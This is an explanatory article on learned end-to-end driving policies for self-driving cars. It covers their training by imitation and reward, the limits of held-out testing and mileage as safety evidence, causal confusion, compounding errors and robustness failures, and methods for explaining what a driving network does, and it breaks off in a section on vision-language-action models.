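# Neural networks that drive cars: why they are hard to explain, and how much training and testing would show that they are safe

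## What is a learned driving policy, and what would show that it is safe?

A self-driving car needs a function, called the driving policy, that turns sensor readings into a path to follow or directly into steering and braking. For more than two decades, programmers wrote large parts of it by hand, as rules about distances, speeds and right of way. In a growing number of cars, the policy is now a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, called parameters. A training procedure sets these parameters using examples of driving (the training set). The resulting policy may drive well, but engineers have no written instructions to compare its behaviour with.

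### One camera frame in two designs

A modular driving system is built from separate parts that work in sequence, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes in order. When the forward camera shows a cyclist about to pass a parked van, localisation software combines the sensor readings with a stored map to find the car's own position. Perception software detects the van and the cyclist, draws a box around each, and estimates its position and speed. Prediction software forecasts the cyclist's motion over the next several seconds, perhaps including a swerve around the van. Planning software picks a path that leaves room, and a controller converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Any of these parts may contain a neural network. The system is divided this way so that people can read what each part passes to the next. If the car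 hits the cyclist, an engineer can check whether the box was missing or the forecast was wrong.

An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn camera images into driving commands. The chipmaker Nvidia built an early one that is small enough to follow, and Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe its nine layers in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. The frame enters as a grid of brightness and colour values, which the first layer rescales. Five convolutional layers then slide small filters over the grid to produce new grids in which certain patterns stand out, such as the outline of the road. Three final layers combine everything into one number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The network uses 1/r because the radius itself would be infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. The system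 has about 250,000 parameters and runs 30 times a second. It only follows a lane, and it does not draw a box around the van at any stage. Bojarski and colleagues add that the layers that extract features cannot be cleanly separated from the layers that steer.

The case for giving up readable steps is that people chose them for their own convenience. A perception module can score well at detecting objects and still discard information the planner needs, and errors accumulate from one module to the next, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*. Training the whole network at once lets every layer adapt to the driving task.

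In practice, the two designs have become more alike. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that many systems called "end-to-end" still produce maps, detected objects or forecasts along the way. They count as end-to-end because training adjusts all of these to improve the final plan. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the name alone whether a system produces anything to inspect.

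### Training by imitation and by reward

Imitation is the older method. Engineers record what the camera showed (x) and what a human driver did with the wheel (y), and the training procedure looks for parameters θ that make the network's output f(x) close to y. Nvidia's network minimised the mean squared error over its N examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

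The procedure calculates how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many times.

The idea goes back to ALVINN, a network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, fed it a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder. The network had only 29 intermediate units between these inputs and its 45 possible steering directions. Collecting enough photographs of real roads seemed impractical, so he generated 1,200 artificial ones, each labelled with the correct direction. After 40 passes through them, the network drove a converted Chevrolet van along 400 metres of wooded campus path, in sunshine, at half a metre per second. His colleagues' hand-built vision software drove the same course twice as fast, but it had taken many months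 to develop, while ALVINN's training took half an hour. A follow-up paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reports that ALVINN later learned from a human driver's example in under five minutes.

Pomerleau already saw a weakness in copying good drivers, who seldom stray from the middle of the lane and so provide few examples of how to get back. A small steering error puts the car in a position that is rare in the training set, the next error is larger, and the car drifts off course. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training set and those that the car meets. Nvidia's engineers countered it by adding artificially shifted and rotated images, each labeled with steering that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. This helps with drift inside a lane, but Xu and colleagues still list the problem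 among the structural limits of imitation, along with the scarcity of rare events in any record of normal driving.

Training by reward needs no driver to copy. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for what follows. Training then makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated the score as a weighted sum of terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying traffic rules and riding comfortably. A single network controlled every road user in each simulated scene, so it practised against copies of itself. It drove 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors. The scenes consisted of boxes and lane lines instead of pictures, so a second stage used 1.83 million images, each paired with a matching scene description, to teach a camera-based network to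 choose the same actions. The finished policy did as well as or better than earlier end-to-end methods, but the comparison took place in photorealistic simulation, not on a street.

Most developers combine the methods, using imitation first to teach ordinary competence and then reward to teach the policy to handle rare and dangerous situations. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect that the reward stage can make a policy better than a good human driver. This is the aim of the training, and they name two obstacles to it: designing the reward well and making the simulation resemble the road.

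### What is on the road in late 2026

Two kinds of product use such networks, and they differ mainly in who has to catch a mistake. In a supervised driver-assistance system, the human driver has to catch it. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver picks a destination, and the car handles steering, speed, lane choice and junctions, while the driver watches the road, stays ready to take over at any moment and remains responsible. With version 12, released in 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Rivian and a partnership of Nvidia and Mercedes have announced products of the same type.

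An automated driving system, or ADS, performs the entire driving task without a supervising driver while it is active. Its software can be much the same as that of a supervised system. Tesla used version 13 of its supervised product in its first robotaxi trials. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), now refers to the company's Robotaxis as vehicles with an ADS, for instance in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), its notice of a petition about alleged speeding. The distinction matters for the evidence because a supervised system's crash record reflects both the network and the person who corrects it, so nobody can tell from that record how the network would do alone.

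An ADS works only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer intends it for. Tesla's Robotaxi service covers parts of six US metropolitan areas, mostly on slower streets, and had driven nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, citing the trade site Electrek. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still carry a safety driver. Some of the cars in Austin have neither steering wheel nor pedals; they made their commercial debut on 3 September, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a much larger service, in 15 US cities, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Earlier in the year it announced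 more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, citing TechCrunch.

A regulator can also shrink an ODD. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the latest cases came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

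How far Waymo's cars count as end-to-end depends on whether the term refers to how the software is trained or how it is structured. The company's commercial fleet runs on a large network that it trains end to end, much as Tesla does, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Yet in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, warned of the risks in relying on a single end-to-end system, though he was talking about Waymo's competitors. Both statements can be true, because a developer can train several parts jointly and still keep them distinct. Waymo (2026) describes a fast part that fuses the sensor data for immediate control and a slower vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, that supplies hints in unusual situations. Waymo's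 *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) explains that the driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that grades it all rest on one underlying model, so all three could share the same errors.

### Examples, held-out data and miles

Arguments about whether a car has had "enough" training or testing often run together three different quantities.

The number of training examples is how much material the procedure uses to set the parameters. Even this is hard to count. Nvidia collected about 72 hours of driving and sampled the video at ten frames a second, because neighbouring frames at a higher rate are nearly identical and add little. That would give at most 2.6 million images, but the engineers then discarded everything except lane-keeping. The count also doesn't reflect how varied the examples are, so ten thousand frames of one empty motorway count the same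 as ten thousand frames of different junctions.

Held-out data are examples that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure error. Without them, a network could score well by memorising. Machine-learning papers call these examples validation or test sets, which can be confused with safety validation, the engineering work of showing that the whole vehicle, including its sensors, brakes and software, is safe enough in use. Miles driven on the road are part of safety validation. Low error on held-out recordings is only weak evidence that the vehicle is safe. Guan and colleagues stress that comparing a policy with logged human paths often fails to capture collisions or whether the policy can recover from its own mistakes.

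The two historical systems show how far apart the quantities can lie.

| System | Training examples | Test on other data | Driving on real roads or paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN (Pomerleau) | 1,200 artificial road images | New artificial images: steering within two steps of the right direction about 90% of the time | 400 metres at half a metre per second |
| Nvidia's network (Bojarski and colleagues) | Frames from about 72 hours of driving | About 3 hours and 100 miles of recorded test routes, replayed in a simulator | A typical local drive, about 98% of the time under network steering; 10 motorway miles without intervention |

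The 98% figure sounds better than it is. For the simulator, Bojarski and colleagues assumed that each human intervention would take six seconds and defined autonomy as one minus the share of time spent on interventions. If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, 98% would mean one every five minutes (6 seconds divided by 0.02 is 300 seconds). The figure also leaves out turns and lane changes. The result was an impressive demonstration that a network could learn to steer from so little data, but it was not a safety validation, and Nvidia did not present it as one.

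El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in five US cities, by the end of June 2026. That total measures exposure to real traffic, but nobody can work out from it how many examples trained the network or how well the network would drive in a sixth city. A company may use its fleet's recordings for training as well as testing, but the recordings it trains on can no longer serve as held-out data.

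### The problem as engineers put it in 2016

In a fatal accident in Florida in 2016, a Tesla Model S running on the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, crashed into a truck that the system had failed to detect. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* asked how anyone would investigate a system that had learned its behaviour. Karl Iagnemma, an MIT robotics researcher who had founded the driverless-taxi company nuTonomy, answered that an end-to-end network would be hard to examine, because developers train it on examples of safe driving and obtain something "whose output is a fairly inscrutable function". He was not diagnosing Autopilot, whose workings Tesla had not disclosed, and he cautioned against treating a single accident as proof that developers had been reckless. End-to-end networks were then used mostly in research vehicles, but ten years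 later they drive cars that carry paying passengers.

Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon who works on automotive software, traced the difficulty to the requirements, which come before any accident. Engineers traditionally write down what a program must do, write the program, and test whether it meets the requirements. With machine learning, he told IEEE Spectrum in *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, "you don't know how to write the requirements". Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like at dusk, so engineers use examples instead. Because the examples replace the specification, a tester has no independent document to check the result against.

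Koopman proposed that carmakers explain to an independent agency why they believe their systems are safe. He wanted the explanation to cover which features the algorithms use, how well the training and test data represent different situations, and how closely the simulations match the places where the car will drive. Safety engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. It is structured, backed by evidence, and tied to a stated use. The evidence can include mileage and error rates, but the developer still has to explain why they support the claim that the system is safe. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that the argument for a supervised system must also cover the human, including how the car monitors the driver's attention and how people behave when they have to intervene.

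Suppose a gust of wind hits a high-sided truck in the next lane and the truck starts to tip towards the car. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few or no such moments, so a developer who claims the car would brake or move away in time needs a reason other than having seen it do so.

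## Why is it hard to predict what a driving network will do?

The tipping truck may be missing from the training set altogether, but engineers also struggle to predict what a network will do in scenes that look much like its training examples. Anyone who has the network's parameters and a camera frame can run it to get the steering command, and will get the same command every time (if the policy draws random numbers, the engineer can fix those too). But nobody has a shorter description of the network's behaviour that also covers the frames nobody has run, in the way that a written rule such as "stay two seconds behind the car in front" covers every road and every car. Engineers can't run every possible frame either. Even if each of the 960 points in ALVINN's camera image could only be black or white, there would be about 10^289 different images. Engineers therefore have to generalise from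 the frames they have tried, and this can go wrong in several ways.

### Cues that merely accompany the right action

Training keeps whatever parameters lower the error on the examples, regardless of why they lower it. Koopman gave IEEE Spectrum the example of a developer who teaches a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around. The network might learn to recognise arms and legs, or orange shirts. Both work equally well on the training set, so the developer can't tell from the error which one it learned. If the examples were collected in summer and nobody wore a hat, the network may also have trouble with the first person it sees in one. In a real case, Google researchers found that their image network recognised dumbbells only if an arm was attached.

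The orange-shirt problem can be fixed by photographing people in other clothes. A misleading cue is harder to deal with when the driver's own actions produce it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while network B sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is a nearly perfect guide to whether the driver is braking, so A can match the driver by using the light and ignoring pedestrians. When A drives the car itself, it waits for the light before braking, but the light comes on only after it brakes. B drives better even though it has less information. A's mistake is called causal confusion, which means treating an effect of the driver's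 action as its cause.

The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and his co-authors also tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. For each task, they trained one network with the expert's previous action in its input and another without it. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. It helps predict the next action because experts mostly keep doing what they were just doing. Both networks had the same architecture, learned from the same demonstrations and reached almost zero error on held-out examples. When the networks had to act on their own, the one without the previous action approached the expert's level as the number of demonstrations grew. The other needed many more demonstrations or never reached that level. In Pong, the network that played worse had the lower held-out error.

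A network can predict held-out recordings better and still drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite another group's results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where a network given the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When the networks drove, the one given the path went little more than half as far as the other, needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, and nobody altered the suspected cue to see whether the driving changed, so the result is consistent with causal confusion but does not prove it.

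Testing on held-out data doesn't reveal the fault because the data come from the same human driver, so the previous action is as good a cue in them as in the training set. It stops being a good cue only when the network takes over the driving and the previous action is its own.

As a remedy, de Haan and his co-authors propose letting the network act with different parts of its input blanked out and keeping the version that does best. In their version of Pong, the picture is reduced to 30 numbers, which gives 2^30, or more than a billion, possible combinations to blank out. They fitted a simple model to guess which combinations were worth trying, and in the two control tasks a few dozen trial runs were enough. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) takes a narrower approach. It assumes that the previous action is what misleads the network, calls the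 result the "copycat problem", and needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the state in which the expert starts and use the results to hide misleading inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they tried it only on two small control tasks.

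All of these methods need either a suspected cue or a way to experiment, and a street scene contains far more possible cues than a game of Pong. Researchers were still building simulators and benchmarks for copycat behaviour in driving planners in 2025. They can also look for the cue inside the trained network, but that has different difficulties.

### Small errors that take the car off the recorded path

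A policy can also go wrong without any misleading cue if it is slightly inaccurate. An open-loop test may not reveal this, because the policy watches a recording and its output has no effect on the next frame, so errors cannot accumulate. In a closed-loop test, the car or the simulator carries out each command and the policy has to deal with the result. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) adds that an open-loop test can accept paths that no real car could follow, for example because they demand too much acceleration.

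The drift that Pomerleau worried about has a mathematical form. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon, proved a bound on how much it can cost, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as follows:

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the expected total penalty over T steps of driving, where the penalty for each step is between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The expert's policy is π*, and the learned policy is π̂. The error rate ε is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into.

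A network that runs 30 times a second, as Nvidia's did, takes 100 steps in a little over three seconds of driving. At an error rate of 0.001, the expected extra cost over those steps would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 if each error affected only the step on which it occurred. The bound allows 100² × 0.001 = 10, which is the expected extra cost when the same errors are spread in the least favourable way. Suppose that the policy is perfect on every step except the first, where it errs with probability 0.1 (still 0.001 on average over the 100 steps), and that it never recovers from an error. Then one drive in ten goes wrong from the start and incurs the full cost on all 100 steps, so the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

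This bound is a worst case. Ross and his co-authors show that some problems reach it, but a car that wanders ten centimetres from the middle of its lane can usually steer back. The bound also stops being informative quite soon, because the total cost can never exceed T, and with ε = 0.001 the bound exceeds T after 1,000 steps, or about half a minute. It explains why a low error rate on recordings doesn't guarantee good driving, but a developer can't use it to predict how often a particular car will leave the road.

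More recordings of the same kind may not improve a driving network. In one experiment, a human steered a kart around a floating track in the game Super Tux Kart, and a simple controller learned to steer from the images. When the controller drove, the kart kept falling off the track. More laps of human driving did not help, because they were all very similar and none showed how to recover.

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learned policy drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation that came up, and these corrections are added to the training set for the next round. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. The guarantee also improves. Apart from a constant, the extra penalty is now at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If u is 1,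 the figure in the example above falls back to 0.1. If even the expert could not rescue the situation, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. The ε in this formula also covers the situations that the learned policy gets into, so it may be larger than the error on the expert's recordings.

Theorists disagree about how bad plain imitation has to be. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the extra cost grows with the square of T partly because of the training method. With a logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to what the expert did, the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the total cost has a fixed ceiling, the extra cost need not grow with T at all. They assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the linear result applies to an expert who always does the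 same thing in the same situation. Human drivers don't, and Foster and colleagues prove that for less consistent experts the extra cost can again grow with the square of T unless mistakes are recoverable.

Steering makes matters worse because it is continuous. A network that picks one of a few moves can match the expert exactly, but a steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. The learner can't tell from the expert's data which of two possible systems it is controlling, and the corrections that would steady one would destabilise the other. In the paper's simulation, every policy learned from the expert eventually did worse than doing nothing.

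They designed that system to be hard, and errors may matter far less for a car in a lane. The exponential result also applies only to policies that respond smoothly to their input and plan one action at a time. Policies that plan a short sequence of actions and then carry it out did better in the simulation, as did diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing random noise. The result most relevant to cars is Simchowitz and colleagues' proof that plain imitation works if the expert's data are spread out enough around the normal path. This gives some theoretical support to Nvidia's use of shifted and rotated images.

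Developers of current end-to-end policies do something similar in closed-loop simulation. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and can show them from positions the camera never occupied. One published policy they tested, UniAD, made errors that grew quickly in closed loop. The rebuilt images were not the cause, because the policies had about the same open-loop error on them as on the real images. The researchers then generated detours by bending and rotating the policies' planned paths, and used these to train a component that corrects the plan. They trained a second component to estimate how well each corrected plan would turn out. UniAD's overall driving score rose from 19.4 to 66.4, and another policy, VAD, went from 31.9 to 67.0. These are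 large gains, but the same simulator produced both the training detours and the test.

Copying human drivers also doesn't show a network which paths a driver would reject. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, searched a library of 16,000 paths for ones that stayed within a metre of the human driver's path on average but failed a rule-based evaluation. They found at least one such path for 85.8% of their training examples, so a policy can stay close to the human path and still choose a bad one. A policy trained to avoid these paths scored 4% higher than the best comparable method on a set of difficult scenes, a modest improvement.

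### Changes in light, weather and starting conditions

Even a policy that drives well in familiar scenes may react to a change that a person would hardly notice. In 2016, Koopman worried that fog, mist or dust would alter what a network recognises. In 2013, researchers changed individual pixels in a picture of a school bus, too slightly for anyone to see, and a learning algorithm no longer classified it as a school bus. Mathematical methods can bound how much such changes affect an output, but applying them to a whole driving network is harder.

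Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested less contrived changes. They gave six driving policies, whose developers had released the trained parameters, real street images with a pedestrian near the car's path. They then made two edited versions of each image. In one, they removed the pedestrian and filled in the background. In the other, they kept the pedestrian but made the picture darker, bluer and grainier to look like night. Separate detection software still found the pedestrian in 90% of the darkened images, but in only 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed.

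For each edit, they measured how far the planned path moved over the next 2.5 seconds. On average, all six policies changed their plans more when the light changed than when a pedestrian in their way disappeared, although a policy that responds to the right things should do the reverse.

| Policy | Planned distance relative to the human driver | Response to the hazard (−1 to 1) | Shift from removing the pedestrian ÷ shift from darkening | Change in planned speed when darkened |
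|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | +37% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | +12% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | −8% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | +16% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | −0.3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −2% |
| Logged human driver | 1.00 | 0.57 | – | – |

The hazard score covers only cases where the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of them. It combines four measures of how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six that also uses a laser scanner, had the highest score and the only 95% interval clearly above zero. DiffusionDrive rarely reacted, but when it did, it usually moved away from the pedestrian. SimLingo changed its plan more often than the other five combined, and more often towards the pedestrian than away. Its developers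 trained it entirely in simulation, whereas the test used real photographs.

In another set of 246 scenes from Singapore, Yang and colleagues counted 787 cases in which a policy's plan would have passed within a metre of the pedestrian if the policy had not seen them. Seeing the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased its distance from the pedestrian by at least half a metre in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

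A careful person slows down at night, but three of the policies planned to go faster in the dark, and their paths passed 24 to 47 centimetres closer to the pedestrian.

Fourteen frames were enough to establish that the lighting mattered more than the pedestrian for every policy, and 51 were enough to show that four of the policies planned a different distance from the human driver's. Establishing whether a policy responds to the hazard at all would take between 57 and 1,326 frames, depending on the policy, though most of those numbers are extrapolated from a pool of 170 frames. There is no figure for SimLingo, whose score was zero. Testing for a response to the hazard takes more frames because only a few contain a pedestrian who requires a reaction, while every frame shows how a policy reacts to darkness.

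The study's tests were all open-loop, so a policy could not correct its plan a moment later. Many of the original cars were standing still, so the researchers had to input a speed of 4 or 8 metres per second, which may have disrupted policies that compare successive frames. None of the six policies is the software in a Waymo or a Tesla. The results are good evidence that a policy can do well on a leaderboard without reacting much to pedestrians, but they don't show how often any commercial car would hit one.

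A change in physical conditions can matter as much as a change in the picture. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a controller that performs a J-turn, in which a car reverses at speed, spins through 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Such a move might one day avoid a collision that braking can't. The controller had a reported success rate of 90.11% on dry asphalt, from a single starting condition. The researchers ran 1,152 simulated trials, covering every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reversing speeds, three angles at which the controller stops the spin, day or night, and three lengths of run afterwards. The car completed the turn in 18.7% of the trials. The researchers accepted only the 16.9% of trials in which it had also stopped spinning and sliding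 by the end.

The fall from 90% to 17% is less alarming than it looks, because the researchers deliberately moved the reversing speed and the angle away from the values the controller had learned. Six of the twelve combinations of these two settings produced no accepted trials, while the best reached 56.2%. The 16.9% is therefore the share of trials accepted across the test grid, not the chance of success on a wet day. Day and night made no difference to this controller because it follows a learned schedule of commands and does not use camera images.

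Still, some of the failures would have been difficult to guess. Every trial failed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Rain makes the road slippery, but it did not lower the acceptance rate overall (22.6%, against 20.1% in clear weather). The rate was only 4.9% in fog, but the car was also rolling slightly at the start of those trials, so the cause is unknown. Stopping the spin later helped at one reversing speed and ruined the turn at another, so an engineer who varied one setting at a time would have missed the pattern.

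Chandra Shekar and colleagues also drove two J-turns with a real Mini Cooper. They chose a low speed at which the simulation predicted the turns would succeed, and both did. But the comparison exposed a fault in the simulator, which had calculated sideways forces of nearly five times the car's weight, more than any tyre can produce on asphalt.

### Are human drivers any easier to predict?

Defenders of learned policies can reply that people are unpredictable too. Nobody can write down the function that a human driver computes, and drivers get tired, look at their phones and misjudge gaps. Licensing authorities still let people drive after a short test, so it seems unfair to demand a full specification of a network.

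This is a good answer to anyone who wants engineers to predict every output before a car may drive. Networks are even easier to test than human drivers in one respect, because an engineer can show the same network the same street a thousand times, with and without the pedestrian, while a human driver would remember the previous rounds.

The reply is weaker as a defence of short tests. A driving examiner relies on much that the test doesn't check. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in an orange shirt will also stop for one in a hat, because people learn what a pedestrian is long before they learn to drive. The experiments on causal confusion show that the same inference can fail for a network, even one with an excellent score. In the study by Yang and his co-authors, the path the human driver took scored 0.57 for its response to the hazard, against 0.10 for the best policy. The human's score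 is somewhat inflated, because the human's path differed from the policies' plans for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, but the gap is wide.

Human errors are also largely independent. If one driver misreads a row of traffic cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly. Every car in a fleet may run the same network, so a mistake by one car is likely to recur when others meet the same situation. Waymo's repeated entries into construction zones in California are consistent with this. When cars share a network, a single software update can correct the whole fleet, but it also changes the function that engineers had tested.

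Finally, investigators can ask a human driver after a crash what he saw and why he didn't brake. His answer may be mistaken or dishonest, but it gives them somewhere to start. With an end-to-end network, they have to infer the reason from the recorded frames, the commands and a very large number of parameters.

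## Can anyone find out why a driving network did what it did?

How far an investigator gets with such an inference depends on why the network is opaque. In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of computing, distinguishes three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, the people who want to understand it may lack the technical training, or it may be hard for anybody to understand because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates.

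A court can end the secrecy by ordering a carmaker to hand over its network, and a safety agency can hire experts, but the network's size would still be a problem. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving network that Nvidia has published, has about 10 billion parameters. An expert reading one per second would need about 317 years to read them all. A computer could print every step of the network's calculation, but the result would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions, and no single step would represent a pedestrian.

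She needs a much shorter account that is still true of the network, and she can check it by testing a prediction drawn from it. For example, if a car failed to brake because its network did not recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, the car should brake for the same woman without the bicycle. Many explanations of driving networks look convincing but fail this kind of check.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

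A heat map is a copy of the camera frame in which bright areas mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Nvidia's engineers made such maps for their steering network in a 2017 paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, and the engineers averaged each stack into a single grid. They enlarged the last layer's grid to the size of the one before it and multiplied the two point by point. They repeated this layer by layer, back to the first, until the result was the size of the camera frame. A pixel ends up bright only if every layer responded strongly there. On road images, the bright areas were mostly lane markings, road edges and other cars.

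The engineers then tested the maps by shifting the bright areas sideways and leaving the rest of the picture alone. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. These tests are good evidence that the network steered by the bright areas, but the map alone would not have been. The method uses only the convolutional layers, so the map would look the same even if the three final layers, which turn the features into a steering command, were scrambled.

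Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned scrambling into a general test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned parameters of image-classifying networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the upper layers were random. Some looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks outlines and needs no training. Other methods, including plain Grad-CAM, passed. The tests did not involve driving networks, but they show that a map can highlight a pedestrian's outline simply because outlines are easy to highlight.

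Even a map that passes shows only where the network was responding. It can't show whether the network responded to the person or to her orange shirt, or whether it steered towards or away from her.

### Intermediate outputs and altered scenes

Many end-to-end systems produce readable intermediate results, such as boxes around detected objects. A developer can attach an extra output to one of the inner layers and train it to draw the boxes. If the box around a cyclist is missing, the network may not have registered the cyclist, though the fault could also lie in the extra output. If the box is there, an investigator still doesn't know whether the planner used it. A strictly modular system gives the planner only the box, but in an end-to-end system the planner usually receives the inner layer's numbers, which contain far more than the boxes, and it may rely on something else in them. To find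 out, an engineer has to change the information about the cyclist inside the network and see whether the plan changes.

Researchers can test a network without access to its internals by altering the scene and seeing whether its response changes. The experiment in which six policies reacted more to darkness than to a pedestrian used this method, which can give a definite answer about cause and effect for a particular frame. The editing must be done carefully, because a network might react to traces of a removed object. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from street videos and had five people rate three editing programs. They chose the program that best erased shadows and reflections along with the object, and still discarded scenes where, for example, the red glow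 of a removed car's tail lights remained on the road.

The larger difficulty is that each experiment tests one change to one scene. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues (2020), in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars*, propose borrowing the methods of experimental psychology. Psychologists learned a lot about human memory by asking people to recall lists of syllables and numbers, long before anyone could observe a memory in the brain. They formed a simple model, derived a prediction, tested it and refined the model. Utesch and colleagues want to do the same with driving networks, to establish whether a car reacts properly to a type of situation regardless of which objects make it up. An investigator would most like to know this, but the paper proposes the method without demonstrating it. The experimenter also has to think of the right cause before she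 can test it.

### Networks that give reasons in words

Finding out why a car did something would be much easier if the car could explain its actions. In 2016, Toyota was already funding an MIT project on vehicles that explain their actions afterward, according to MIT Technology Review. Several developers now build vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and produce both text and a path for the car. Nvidia's Alpamayo family is the best studied of these because outsiders can download the parameters.

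*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how an Alpamayo model works. A language network receives images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a written prompt. It writes a short text, one word or part of a word at a time, that links a driving decision to its causes, such as stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a series of accelerations and curvatures, which the software converts into a path. Nvidia introduced this approach in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), aiming for the stated decisions to directly condition or control the path.

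The design allows this but does not ensure it. While the action expert works, it has access to the language network's stored intermediate results for everything that network has processed, including the images. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the arrangement as a product of two probabilities:

$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=\pi(z\mid o)\;\pi(a\mid z,o)$$

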